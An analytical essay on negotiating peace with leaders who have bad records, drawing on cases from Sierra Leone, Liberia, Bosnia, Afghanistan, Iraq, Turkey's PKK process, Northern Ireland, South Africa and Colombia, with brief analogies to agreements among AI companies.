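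Sankoh's control over his fighters was also uncertain. Other men had commanded them during the more than two years he spent in detention before Lomé, and his most powerful commander broke with him in December 1999. Giving Sankoh a high office could secure his cooperation without guaranteeing that his commanders and fighters would cooperate.

Charles Taylor, who started Liberia's civil war in 1989, signed several agreements that failed. In 1995 an agreement reached in Abuja, Nigeria, gave him and other faction leaders seats on a ruling council. Heavy fighting broke out in the capital the following April. A revised agreement in August 1996 set a timetable for disarmament and threatened sanctions against faction leaders who obstructed it. A large West African force led by Nigeria collected weapons from most of the fighters before the election.

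Taylor won that election in July 1997 with about 75% of the vote. Many observers thought Liberians voted for him because they expected him to resume the war if he lost. As president, he refused to let the West African force rebuild the army, filled the security services with his own men and supported the RUF across the border. A new rebellion began in 1999, and he resigned and left the country in 2003.

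Taylor formally complied with the 1996 agreement more than Savimbi or Sankoh did with theirs. It called for disarmament and an election, and both took place. But Taylor won the election, so he never had to accept defeat, and most of the outside pressure on him then ended. The agreement's safeguards did little to restrain him once he had the state's power to appoint officers and buy weapons.

All four leaders commanded forces that had committed atrocities, so that record cannot explain why Mozambique turned out better. Earlier broken agreements might explain more, because Savimbi had already abandoned one by 1994 and Sankoh by 1999, but Taylor had too, and he still allowed his men to disarm. The clearest difference in Mozambique is that Renamo's fighters gave up most of their weapons before Dhlakama learned whether he had won the election, and he had few means of resuming the war. Four countries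 are too few to separate the effect of that sequence from the effects of money, peacekeepers and Dhlakama's preferences.

### Armed groups left outside

If some leaders are too dangerous to include, the others might make peace without them. Desirée Nilsson tested this in *Partial Peace* (2008), using data on how governments and individual rebel groups behaved after settlements in civil wars since the end of the Cold War. She found that groups left out of a settlement might keep fighting, but that excluding them did not make the signatories more likely to break the peace with each other. She argues that this is because signatories have already allowed for the trouble excluded groups may cause when they sign.

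A settlement can therefore survive between its signatories without ending the war. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, says Sudan's agreements tend to cover only some of the country's armed groups, so fighting continues. When agreements do work, patronage is one reason, as in 2005, when oil revenue paid for a vast expansion of the government's budget.

Excluded groups may also do more damage than Nilsson's result suggests. Johnson, in *Causal Pathways of Rebel Defection from Negotiated Settlements*, argues that unhappy factions can leave a settlement by allying with armed groups outside it. A commander who dislikes the terms would prefer to start his own rebellion, but if he cannot get the money, weapons and recruits, he may have to disarm on bad terms. An alliance with an excluded group gives him another option, although he will probably lose some independence.

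Johnson traced what happened to every rebel party to a settlement in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 2015. More than a third of the defections were alliances with another armed group. Standard datasets can miss these because they follow each named group separately. The Uganda People's Democratic Army, for example, signed peace agreements with the government in 1988 and 1990. The group disappears from the data after 1987, so researchers count the conflict as resolved. But only a small part of the movement demobilised, and most of its remaining forces joined the Lord's Resistance Army, which fought on for years.

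Partial settlements could therefore look more stable in such data than they were. But Nilsson and Johnson may both be right, because the leaders who signed can honor the agreement while some of their commanders leave.

AI companies face a version of this risk. If a chief executive agreed to stop a line of research, the staff who objected could move to a company that hadn't signed the agreement and continue the work there. They would need an employer with enough computing power, but not weapons or territory. Johnson's figures don't measure how often this would happen, but they are a reason to ask which developers remain outside an agreement and whom they might hire.

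### Groups that split during the talks

A leader can also lose followers before he signs anything. In *Fueling Factionalism?*, Duursma and Fliervoet measured how often rebel groups split during peace processes. Their main dataset has 1,818 observations from 1975 to 2011, each covering one rebel group and one government in a year of active fighting. Earlier studies dated a split to the year the new group first appeared in conflict data, on average 3.4 years after it broke away. Duursma and Fliervoet used the year of the break, so they could see whether talks were under way at the time.

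The table shows their estimates of the chance of a split in a given year, with other factors held equal.

| Stage | Chance with no peace process | Chance at this stage | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any peace process | 0.5% | 3.3% | 1% level |
| Talks continue, no agreement that year | 0.7% | 11.6% | 1% level |
| Parties conclude an agreement | 0.7% | 2.9% | 5% level |

The risk was highest in years when talks dragged on. The researchers had expected it to peak when talks started and when an agreement was signed. The start of talks raised the risk significantly only when the analysis included years without active fighting, and efforts to implement an agreement did not raise it significantly with or without those years.

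The 11.6% figure warrants some caution. A split can itself prevent an agreement, and the year then counts as one in which talks continued without result. Splits are also rare, and only 29 of the splinter groups broke away in a year of active fighting. The researchers' coefficients imply that a peace process multiplied the odds of a split by about 6.4, or by about 3.3 when they matched peace-process years with similar years that had none. The effect remained statistically significant after matching, but some differences between the two sets of years remained.

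Rebel movements can split over who should be the counterpart in talks. In 1998, as the former Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere prepared to mediate peace talks for Burundi, he recognised Léonard Nyangoma as the leader of a rebel movement, the CNDD. Followers of a rival, Jean-Bosco Ndayikengurukiye, objected and broke away just before the talks began. Governments sometimes invite one commander and exclude another to cause such a split. That may weaken an enemy on the battlefield, but it also leaves the invited commander with fewer fighters to bind to an agreement.

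### How a hostile record can help

A leader known for hostility may be better able to keep their own side united during a compromise. Suppose voters in Arvia think there is a 50% chance that an inspection agreement with Belland would be safe. They know that their hawkish president would propose a safe agreement 80% of the time and an unsafe one only 10% of the time. If she proposes one, they should raise their estimate to about 89%. A proposal from a dovish president, who would propose every safe agreement and 80% of unsafe ones, should raise it to only about 56%. The hawk's proposal is stronger evidence of safety because she was less likely to make it.

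In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested whether the public reacts this way. In survey experiments, they described a hypothetical president to American respondents, varying whether he was a hawk or a dove and whether he sought reconciliation with an adversary. Hawks were better placed at home to seek it. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it and were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage whether the overture succeeded or failed.

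These experiments measured how a leader's own public reacts to an overture. They did not test whether hawks keep their agreements, or whether the adversary finds a hawk's promise more believable. The imaginary presidents also differed in their foreign policy views, not in whether they had killed civilians or broken promises, so the results can't be used to defend someone like Sankoh.

The closest evidence on armed groups is about their leaders' backgrounds. Duursma and Fliervoet cite Austin Doctor, who found in 2020 that rebel groups were more likely to stay united under leaders with combat experience and more likely to fragment under leaders with political experience. For a government seeking an agreement, a field commander's signature might therefore be more reliable than that of the movement's more agreeable political spokesman. But if the commander later abandons the agreement, his fighters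 may follow him, as most of Savimbi's did in 1992.

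## What happens when a leader is excluded, arrested or replaced?

Opponents who refuse to deal with a leader still need his forces to stop fighting. At the talks that ended the war in Bosnia, American negotiators bypassed two such leaders by dealing with their patron in Serbia.

### Dayton, 1995

The Bosnian Serbs, led politically by Radovan Karadžić and militarily by Ratko Mladić, had been fighting Bosnia's government since 1992. In July 1995 a United Nations tribunal indicted both men for genocide, so neither could safely attend a conference in the United States. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, had armed and financed the Bosnian Serbs. He had "the reputation of being the main culprit", according to the Belgrade magazine Vreme, but the tribunal had not charged him.

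On 29 August the Bosnian Serb leaders signed an agreement in Belgrade that gave Milošević his mandate in writing, with the head of the Serbian Orthodox Church as witness. AIM's *Milosevic Decides on His Own* (1995) sets out the terms. Milošević would lead a delegation of six that included three Bosnian Serbs, Karadžić and Mladić among them. He could change its members, and he would decide if it split evenly. The delegation could sign a peace plan without sending it to the Bosnian Serb assembly, which had rejected earlier plans. In Putnam's terms, Milošević had removed a Level II vote before the main bargaining began.

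Karadžić had little choice, because Croatia's army had just overrun the neighbouring Serb-held region of Krajina and Serbia had kept its border with the Bosnian Serbs under embargo for a year. AIM also reported that Milošević seemed to have signed an unpublished promise to accept no less than certain minimum terms, including a compact territory. The American negotiator, Richard Holbrooke, arrived the day after the signing, hours after NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb positions. He expected a tirade, but Milošević did not mention the bombing for two hours, according to Transitions Online.

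The exclusion was never complete. Holbrooke met Karadžić and Mladić at a villa near Belgrade in September, and the two agreed to pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo. *The Hague Handicap* (Todorovic, 1995) reported that by late October the Bosnian Serb parliament was resolving to inform Milošević of its positions. Other Bosnian Serb politicians went to the talks at Dayton, Ohio, in November, but Milošević negotiated without them and gave up the Serb-held suburbs of Sarajevo. They saw the final map only shortly before the ceremony and refused to initial the agreement. Within days Milošević got Karadžić to accept it.

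The agreement kept Bosnia as one state, with 49% of the land in a Serb entity and 51% in a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. It also barred the tribunal's fugitives from public office. The war ended and has not resumed. Milošević, the substitute at Dayton, controlled supplies that the absent Bosnian Serb leaders needed, whereas Israel's choice of delegates at Madrid had left control with the absent PLO. The Bosnian Serbs were also losing the war, and NATO led a force of about 60,000 to enforce the terms, so Milošević's authority was only part of the reason they complied.

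Relying on Milošević had drawbacks. In reports from Dayton quoted by Interview.ba, Holbrooke complained that Milošević often lied about facts or changed his position on points that seemed settled. Milošević also had a say in how far the Bosnian Serbs would be weakened. In the State Department's *Richard Holbrooke, Roberts Owen Interview* (1996), Holbrooke recalled that Croatian and Bosnian government troops were about 20 kilometres from Banja Luka, the largest Serb-held city, when Milošević begged him to stop them.

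Holbrooke asked them to stop, though he denied doing it for Milošević. He feared 200,000 more refugees and expected any settlement to return Banja Luka to the Serbs anyway. Milošević and Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, had also described the city as a counterweight to Karadžić. But Karadžić was still in power the following summer, and Holbrooke told his interviewers that this made him wonder whether the decision had been right.

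Karadžić ignored demands to step aside until July 1996, when Holbrooke spent ten hours negotiating with Milošević to get him out. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that even Holbrooke called the result "just a piece of paper". Karadžić left office, but Serbian authorities did not arrest him until 2008, or Mladić until 2011. Dayton left out Kosovo, a province of Serbia where Milošević's forces were at war within three years. Western governments might have pressed Milošević harder there if they had not needed his cooperation in Bosnia, but that is hard to establish.

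### Bonn and Doha

In late 2001 the United Nations brought four Afghan groups to Bonn to form an interim government. The largest was the Northern Alliance, which had just driven the Taliban out of Kabul with American help. The organisers did not invite the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September. The delegates chose Hamid Karzai to lead the new administration and gave the Northern Alliance the ministries of defence, the interior and foreign affairs.

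Some Taliban leaders discussed surrender with Karzai in December 2001. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, publicly ruled out any arrangement that let the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, live freely in Afghanistan. Within a few years the Taliban were fighting a large insurgency. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy who had chaired the Bonn talks, later called leaving the Taliban out of them a mistake.

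Brahimi may be right, but inviting the Taliban to Bonn would have been difficult because they were collapsing that week and the Northern Alliance might have walked out. A better opportunity probably came in the next two years, when defeated commanders wanted safety and could have accepted a modest offer. Historians disagree about how many would have taken it. The insurgency had other causes, including refuge in Pakistan and abuses by the new government's allies.

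By the time the United States negotiated with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, the Afghan government was the excluded party. The Taliban called it a puppet and refused to negotiate with it, and the United States eventually agreed to negotiate without it. In the agreement of 29 February 2020, the United States promised to withdraw all its troops within 14 months. The Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies, and to begin talks with other Afghans on 10 March.

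The agreement also provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners, but they were in the Afghan government's custody. President Ashraf Ghani said the next day that he had not committed to releasing them. He released them under American pressure over the following six months, and the talks between Afghans did not start until September. By then the Taliban knew when the Americans planned to leave and had little reason to compromise. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

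The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later judged that the American decision to withdraw was the most important factor in the Afghan army's collapse. Ghani's government was also corrupt and divided, and might have lost even if it had taken part in the talks. Still, with that government excluded, Washington made a promise that only Kabul could carry out. A government that promises limits on AI training has the same problem unless it can order its companies to comply or they have already agreed to.

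### Excluding a whole category

In Iraq, the American-led occupation excluded people by rank. Its first order, on 16 May 2003, removed members of the top four levels of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs. It also dismissed any full party member in the top three layers of management in ministries, hospitals, universities and other public bodies. A week later, a second order dissolved the army and put several hundred thousand soldiers and defence employees out of work.

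The head of the occupation authority, Paul Bremer, expected the first order to affect about 20,000 people. Later estimates of the dismissals range from about 20,000 to 100,000. The higher figures include many teachers, who had often joined the party to keep their jobs. The estimates vary widely partly because some people fled before they were dismissed and others won exemptions. Iraqi politicians later took over the process, and in 2010 a commission barred about 500 candidates from a parliamentary election.

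Critics blame de-Baathification for the insurgency and, later, for the rise of Islamic State, whose commanders included former officers of Saddam's army. Bremer replied that the army had already gone home and that Shia and Kurdish leaders would not have accepted its return. Most dismissed Baathists never took up arms. The orders to remove Baathists and dissolve the army came a week apart, in a country with looted arms depots and a Sunni minority that had just lost power, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

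The career of an officer who joined Islamic State is more direct evidence of a link with the army's dissolution than with the dismissal of civilian party members. I think the strongest complaint against the first order is that it dismissed people for their rank rather than their conduct. A headmaster who had joined the party for promotion could lose his job while a low-ranking member who had informed on his neighbours kept his. People judged by rank also had no reason to cooperate, because behaving well could not improve their position.

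### How much does removing a rebel leader help?

In *Killing Kony*, Tiernay (2015) combined original data on rebel leaders with existing data on heads of state. He found that civil wars were 398% more likely to end when a rebel group's leader was captured or killed.

An increase of 398% makes something almost five times as likely, but the resulting probability depends on the starting one. If a war normally has a 4% chance of ending in a given year, the chance would rise to about 20%. If the normal chance were 10%, it would rise to about 50%.

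Losing a leader in this way is also rare. In an invented example, rebel groups lose their leader in 20 of 1,000 years of civil war, counting each war separately. About 39 wars would end in the other 980 years, at the 4% rate, and four would end in those 20, so most wars would end without anyone catching the leader. If one of those four wars had continued, the ratio between the two rates would drop from five to less than four. Real estimates based on few events are fragile in the same way.

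It is also hard to tell whether a leader's removal ends a war or the war's end leads to the removal. In May 2009 Sri Lankan troops killed Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, after trapping the last of his fighters on a strip of coast. The war ended at once, but it was already ending. Tiernay's result held when he matched similar cases, but matching cannot account for factors missing from the data, such as a collapse in the weeks before the leader's death. We also cannot learn from a war that ends in a rout whether a successor would have kept an agreement.

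Tiernay also found that wars were less likely to end while a group's founder led it. This agrees with Cunningham and Sawyer's finding that governments and founders were less likely to negotiate. A government leader who was in office when the war began was more likely to end it than a replacement was. Timing could explain part of this, since short wars end under their first leader and successors inherit the long ones. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a new head of government will automatically make peace easier.

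### Öcalan

Turkish agents seized Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), in Kenya in February 1999. Tiernay's results support opposite predictions for this case, because Öcalan was captured but still led the group he had founded. Erdoğdu argues that the arrest improved the chances of a settlement at first and reduced them later.

During his trial Öcalan offered to serve the Turkish state and said that his fighters would leave the mountains if it recognised Kurds' cultural rights. The court sentenced him to death in June, but the government did not execute him. In August he called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal from Turkey, and the PKK's leaders in the field obeyed. He also ordered several senior members to surrender as a gesture. Fifteen returned to Turkey within two weeks, and the authorities arrested them all.

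Turkish forces killed nearly 500 PKK fighters during the withdrawal, and thousands more quit the organisation. Öcalan had largely shown that he could control the PKK, but the government would not negotiate. It may have seen little reason to make concessions for a peace that it seemed to be getting without them.

Öcalan then had less to gain from moderation. At a PKK congress in 2003, members who wanted to give up armed struggle won most of the executive posts, but Öcalan backed the hardliners, and the PKK ended its ceasefire in June 2004. Erdoğdu explains his choice as an attempt to force the state back into negotiations and hold a divided organisation together. As a prisoner, Öcalan had to act quickly, because the commanders in the field could become more independent of him every year.

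By the time serious talks took place, those commanders had become a second centre of power. The government negotiated secretly with the PKK from 2006 to 2011 and more openly from late 2012 to 2015. Its officials had to deal with Öcalan in prison and with PKK leaders in Iraq's Qandil mountains and in Europe. Political scientists call actors who must consent to a deal *veto players*, and each one makes agreement harder. If the government offered local self-rule but no amnesty, for example, Öcalan might accept, but commanders who would face prison could refuse.

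Erdoğdu does not claim that this dual leadership caused the process to collapse in 2015. He notes that the state let Öcalan receive visitors during talks and cut him off when fighting intensified. That gave the government power over its counterpart but made it harder for Öcalan to control his commanders at the worst moments. Nobody can know whether talks in 1999 would have succeeded, so the missed opportunity is an inference.

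### The PKK process up to December 2026

The latest attempt began in October 2024, when Devlet Bahçeli, a far-right ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, reached out to Öcalan. Hürriyet Daily News' *PKK leader declares 'end of violence-based' era in fresh message* (2026) describes what followed. Öcalan told the PKK to disband in February 2025, and in May it announced that it had done so. PKK members symbolically burned weapons in Iraq that summer, and a parliamentary commission adopted its report in February 2026.

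In August 2026, Turkey's ruling alliance proposed a law that would protect many former PKK militants from prosecution and suspend some prison sentences (Devranoglu and Hayatsever, 2026, *Turkey unveils draft law to reintegrate PKK militants, achieve peace*). The conflict had killed more than 40,000 people since 1984. Al-Monitor's *How Turkey's PKK amnesty law entwines Kurds' hopes with Erdogan's ambitions* (2026) called the proposal the first legislation to come out of direct negotiations with Öcalan and said it might win Erdoğan the votes he needs for a third term.

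Parliament passed the law on 10 August, but former fighters cannot use it yet. Security agencies must first find that the PKK has stopped operating and handed over all its weapons, and the National Security Council must then confirm this, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye prepares next phase of PKK disarmament*. The law does not settle what will happen to Öcalan. In September a presidential adviser said that Öcalan would take part in the subcommittee on disarmament from prison, according to Newsit's *Ο Αμπντουλάχ Οτσαλάν θα συμμετάσχει στην επιτροπή αφοπλισμού του PKK* (2026).

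The PKK said on 13 November that it had moved all its armed members out of Turkey and emptied more than ten caves near the border, according to Sözcü's *PKK'dan açıklama* (2026). In the same statement, the group accused the government of taking no concrete steps in return, asked for conditions in which Öcalan could live and work freely, and said its members would return once the legal system allowed them to take part in politics. Turkish security sources confirmed some movement, saying the PKK left another 14 shelters in northern Iraq on 18 November, according to the pro-government Daily Sabah's *PKK abandons more shelters in Iraq as terror-free Türkiye gains pace* (2026).

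The National Security Council praised the progress at its 26 November meeting but did not confirm disarmament, although many people had expected it to. The law sets no deadline for confirmation, as Bianet reported in *MGK "teyit, tespit" yapmadı, bildiri her zamanki gibi*. The government wants verified disarmament before it grants legal relief, while the PKK wants legal guarantees before its members come home. Each side would lose bargaining power by moving first, which is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described.

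A parliamentary committee to monitor the process first met on 4 December, with 15 of its 19 seats filled, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Monitoring panel holds first meeting on anti-terror bid*. The main opposition New Party and the nationalist İYİ Party had refused to join. The New Party had taken part in earlier committees, but its chairman, Özgür Özel, cited the government's continuing crackdown on opposition parties and journalists as the reason for staying out of this one, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament sets committee to oversee 'terror-free Türkiye' bid*. If the opposition later wins an election, it may not feel bound by a process it declined to oversee.

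After just over 26 years in prison, Öcalan could still get the PKK to announce its dissolution. This is strong evidence of his control. Getting the commanders to obey the order to surrender all their weapons would be a harder test, and they have yet to do so.

### Do indictments prolong wars?

The 1995 indictments of Karadžić and Mladić made it easier to keep them away from the Dayton talks. But an indictment can also give a leader a reason to keep fighting, because he might be imprisoned if the war ends.

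In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), Alyssa Prorok studied pairs of governments and rebel groups in civil wars from 2002 to 2013. She found that involvement by the International Criminal Court (ICC) made a conflict less likely to end where leaders faced a fairly low risk of punishment at home. This effect weakened as the risk increased.

Suppose a rebel leader thinks peace carries a 10% risk of prison at home, and that an ICC warrant raises his total risk to 50%. The warrant gives him a much stronger motive to keep fighting. A leader who already expects an 80% chance of prison or execution at home has much less to fear from a warrant.

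Daniel Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018) compares how often leaders who had presided over mass atrocities and other leaders went into exile before and after 1998. That year, British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, and states adopted the treaty that created the ICC. Before 1998, the two groups were about equally likely to go into exile. Afterwards, the leaders who had presided over atrocities were about six times less likely to do so. A leader who cannot retire safely abroad may decide to stay in power.

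Krcmaric's later book, *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), argues that the same fear also makes leaders less likely to order atrocities. Prorok's study could not capture that benefit because it measured how wars ended. The two scholars agree that the threat of prosecution can prolong a war, but neither study settles whether the atrocities it prevents outweigh the extra fighting.

Both designs have weaknesses. The ICC tends to take up severe conflicts, which might have lasted longer anyway. Prorok tried to correct for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions about how the court chooses its cases. Krcmaric's comparison covers a period in which much else changed, including the end of the Cold War, during which the superpowers had often found refuge for allies who lost power.

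The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Kony, whom the ICC had charged in 2005, failed to sign a peace agreement in 2008, and his representatives had named the warrants as an obstacle. Charles Taylor resigned as Liberia's president two months after a court made his indictment public in 2003. Nigeria gave him asylum but surrendered him in 2006, so later leaders have reason to distrust such offers.

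The Hague tribunal indicted Milošević in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. He accepted NATO's terms about a week later. They required him to withdraw his forces from Kosovo but left him in office, where he was safe from arrest.

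## What can be demanded of a leader with a bad record, and what must be offered?

NATO's terms in 1999 did not require Milošević to answer for what his forces had already done, which probably made them easier to accept. Northern Ireland's peace talks had also set the past aside, and their rules about present conduct applied to every party.

### Northern Ireland, 1996–1998

About 3,500 people died in the Northern Ireland conflict between the late 1960s and 1998. Unionists wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists wanted to join the Republic of Ireland. Sinn Féin, a nationalist party, was the political ally of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had killed more people than any other group. Two small unionist parties also had ties to armed groups known as loyalists. One of them, the Ulster Democratic Party (UDP), spoke for the Ulster Defence Association.

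The IRA and the main loyalist groups declared ceasefires in 1994, but all-party talks did not follow. The British government and the unionists wanted the IRA to hand over some weapons before Sinn Féin could take part. Republicans objected that nobody had asked for this before the ceasefire. The British and Irish governments referred the dispute to a panel led by George Mitchell, a former US senator. The panel concluded that the armed groups would not give up any weapons before talks, although many of the people it consulted thought they should (International Body on Arms Decommissioning, 1996). It suggested that the groups hand over some weapons during the talks instead.

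The panel also proposed that every party make six commitments, which became known as the Mitchell Principles:

- to settle political questions by democratic and exclusively peaceful means
- to work for the total disarmament of all paramilitary groups
- to let an independent commission verify that disarmament
- to renounce force and threats as ways of influencing the talks, and oppose their use by others
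- to abide by any agreement the talks produced, and try to change it only by peaceful methods
- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and take effective steps to prevent them

The panel added that an election might build confidence if it was broadly acceptable. The British prime minister, John Major, took up the idea, but many nationalists saw it as another delay. On 9 February 1996 the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people.

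The election to choose the parties at the talks went ahead on 30 May, and its designers wanted the loyalist parties to get in. Voters filled 90 seats in local constituencies, and each of the ten most popular parties then received two more. The UDP won only 2.2% of the vote and no constituency seat, so it got in only because of this rule. Sinn Féin won 15.5%, but the governments would not admit it without a new ceasefire. When the talks opened on 10 June, officials turned its leaders away at the gate.

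The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin accepted the Mitchell Principles on 9 September. Two days later the IRA said it would have problems with parts of them, but that it was not a participant in the talks. The Ulster Unionists, the largest unionist party, asked the governments to expel Sinn Féin, but they refused. Sinn Féin was thus acceptable as a counterpart and had a mandate from its voters, but it had signed a promise about weapons that the IRA held.

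Two parties missed part of the Northern Ireland peace talks in early 1998 because of killings linked to their armed allies. In January the Ulster Defence Association admitted that its members had taken part in a series of killings of Catholics. Its political ally, the Ulster Democratic Party, walked out on 26 January, just before the British and Irish governments could expel it, and returned four weeks later. On 20 February the governments suspended Sinn Féin for 17 days after the police blamed the IRA for two killings in Belfast. Both parties were back before the talks produced the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April.

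### Why the principles were easier to accept than a verdict on the past

To reach a verdict on the past, the parties would have had to agree about who had started the conflict and which killings were justified. The panel wrote that people on both sides had given it arguments "steeped in history" for distrusting the other, and it warned the parties against resorting to such grievances. Accepting the principles did not require Sinn Féin to call the IRA's campaign a crime or unionists to forgive it.

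A rule about conduct also covers something a party can still change. No party could undo the bombings of the 1970s, but it could try to stop the next one, and would lose its seat if it failed. The rule had to apply to everyone, because Sinn Féin might have rejected a special oath for republicans as a demand for surrender. In practice the burden was less equal, since a party without an armed ally could keep the principles with almost no effort.

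Both sides criticised how the governments enforced the principles. Any participant could complain that another had "demonstrably dishonoured" them, but the two governments, which wanted an agreement, decided what to do about it. Many unionists thought 17 days was a trivial penalty for two deaths. Sinn Féin said the governments were punishing it for the acts of a separate organisation, on the word of a police chief and without a proper hearing.

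The governments had a practical reason to be lenient with the loyalists. A decision needed support from parties that together had won most of the unionist vote in 1996, and from parties that had won most of the nationalist vote. Unionist parties had won about 52.4% of all votes, and the Ulster Unionists' 24.2% was less than half of that. Two other unionist parties had left in 1997 over the terms for admitting Sinn Féin, so the Ulster Unionists needed at least one loyalist party to pass a decision.

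The UDP's control was shaky too. In early January 1998, Ulster Defence Association prisoners voted to withdraw their support for the talks. The Northern Ireland secretary, Mo Mowlam, went into the Maze prison and persuaded them to change their minds. Permanently expelling the UDP early on might have removed the politicians who were arguing for the ceasefire.

No paramilitary group disarmed during the talks, although the panel had suggested it. The Good Friday Agreement required the parties only to use any influence they had to bring about disarmament within two years. The IRA first put weapons out of use in October 2001, and the independent commission reported in September 2005 that the IRA had finished. The principles kept the parties talking but were much less effective at getting rid of weapons.

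In the invented dispute over computing centres, Arvia could demand that Belland's security chief publicly admit he was wrong to cut off the accident reports, but he would probably refuse. Arvia could instead propose that both countries report every serious accident within three days, and that either may suspend the other's inspections if a report is missing. The chief's record would still justify checking his reports closely.

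### What a leader risks by signing

Northern Ireland's negotiators also had to offer concessions to the paramilitaries. The panel recommended that nobody be prosecuted for possessing weapons they handed in, and that police not examine those weapons for forensic evidence. The Good Friday Agreement provided for the release of paramilitary prisoners within two years, including people convicted of murder. Many victims' families found the releases the hardest part to accept.

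Leaders elsewhere have had good reason to ask for protection. In *The Politics of Risking Peace Revisited*, Tappe Ortiz (2024) tracked rebel leaders who signed peace agreements between 1975 and 2018. About one third were exiled, imprisoned or killed, or otherwise died unnaturally. The others went into politics or continued to rebel. She uses Niger as an example of leaders being punished and Colombia as an example of leaders going unpunished.

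The figure shows that exile, prison or a violent death is common enough among leaders who sign for a sensible leader to worry about it. It does not show that signing is more dangerous than fighting on, because the study covers only leaders who signed. If a commander thinks he has a one-in-three chance of meeting one of these fates if he signs and a one-in-two chance if he fights on, he is safer signing.

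Even in Colombia, some of the danger to rebel leaders who made peace came from assassins. Carlos Pizarro led the M-19 guerrillas out of the war in 1990 and ran for president, but a gunman killed him within weeks. Attackers had also killed many members of the Patriotic Union, a party the country's largest rebel group, the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), helped found in 1985. Colombia Reports' *Evading justice or death* (2019) found that at least eight senior and mid-level FARC figures had disappeared since the group's 2016 peace agreement, some of them apparently afraid for their lives. One, Jesús Santrich, was also wanted in the United States on drug charges and soon announced he was taking up arms again. An amnesty would not have protected these leaders from assassins, so they also needed bodyguards and a government willing to pay for them.

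### South Africa: amnesty in return for disclosure

The negotiators who ended apartheid promised an amnesty for political crimes but left its terms to the new parliament. Parliament's 1995 law required each perpetrator to apply individually to a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Applicants had to show that the act had a political objective and disclose all the relevant facts. Those who had committed the gravest abuses had to do so at a public hearing. No applicant had to apologise. Successful applicants became immune from prosecution and civil claims.

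More than 7,000 people applied, and the committee granted amnesty to fewer than one in five. Many of the rest were ordinary prisoners whose crimes had no political purpose. The hearings produced information that no trial had. Some families learned who had killed their relatives and where the police had buried them.

The bargain depended on the threat of a trial. Former police officers applied for amnesty in large numbers after a court convicted Eugene de Kock, the commander of a police death squad, and evidence began to implicate his colleagues. Few army officers applied. In October 1996 a court acquitted the former defence minister, Magnus Malan, and his co-defendants of murder, and an officer who expected the same result had little to gain from confessing publicly.

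The family of Steve Biko, an activist who died in 1977 of injuries from police custody, opposed the amnesty from the start. With other victims' families, they asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the law because it took away their right to go to court. The judges upheld it in 1996. They reasoned that much of the truth would stay hidden without an incentive to tell it, and that the transition might not have happened without the promise of amnesty.

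The policemen involved in Biko's death then applied for amnesty, claiming that he had hit his head in a scuffle. The committee refused them in 1999, and prosecutors never put them on trial. Biko's family had lost their legal challenge to amnesty because amnesty was supposed to bring out the truth, but they got neither a full account nor a conviction.

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, who took very few to court. In 2025, after relatives of victims sued the government, President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a judicial inquiry into whether politicians had blocked these cases. The politicians who negotiated the transition got what they needed from the amnesty long before victims were offered reparations in 2003. The government offered each victim the commission had recognised a single payment of 30,000 rand, roughly a quarter of what the commission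 had proposed paying over six years.

An agreement for AI companies to report dangerous incidents could face the same problem that Malan's acquittal created. If a report can start a prosecution and unreported incidents usually go undetected, an executive has good reason to say nothing. A promise of leniency for prompt and complete reports would help only if inspectors had a real chance of finding incidents that companies left out.

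### Colombia: shorter sentences in return for disclosure

Colombia's 2016 agreement offered FARC members an amnesty for rebellion and related offences, but not for war crimes or crimes against humanity. Those cases went to a new tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), which concentrates on the guerrillas and soldiers most responsible for the worst crimes. According to JusticeInfo's *Colombia* (2025), those who admit responsibility, tell the truth and make amends to their victims can receive five to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison. Those who refuse face a trial and up to 20 years in prison.

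The same tribunal thus offers lighter sentences to those who admit their crimes and imposes harsher ones on those who deny them and are convicted. Colonel Héber Hernán Gómez admitted his part in an army unit's killings of civilians, whom soldiers had passed off as rebels killed in combat. He received six years and five months of restricted liberty. Colonel Hernán Mejía, whom the JEP charged in the same group of cases, denied responsibility and went to trial, where he risked the maximum sentence of 20 years.

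The first sentences came in September 2025, seven years after the tribunal opened. On 16 September it sentenced seven former FARC leaders to eight years for the group's kidnappings, of which the JEP has counted more than 21,000. Two days later it sentenced Gómez and 11 other former soldiers over 135 killings. Their projects include searching for missing people, clearing landmines and building memorials. The tribunal took seven months off the required work of most of the FARC leaders because they had already done similar projects.

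In *A Milestone for Transitional Justice in Colombia* (2025), the International Center for Transitional Justice, which supports tribunals and truth commissions of this kind, welcomed the sentences as justice for the atrocities. But Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom the FARC had held for more than six years, felt "humiliated" by a ruling that she thought favoured its leaders, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. Camilo Suárez, one of the judges, said some victims' dissatisfaction was understandable because nobody could repair such crimes.

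Many Colombians seem to share Betancourt's view. JusticeInfo describes two surveys, five years apart, in which the political scientists Sandra Botero and Juan Carlos Rodríguez Raga asked more than 1,500 people about a hypothetical killer. More favoured prison than house arrest with mine clearance. The tribunal also let the FARC leaders keep their political rights, and two of those it sentenced were sitting senators.

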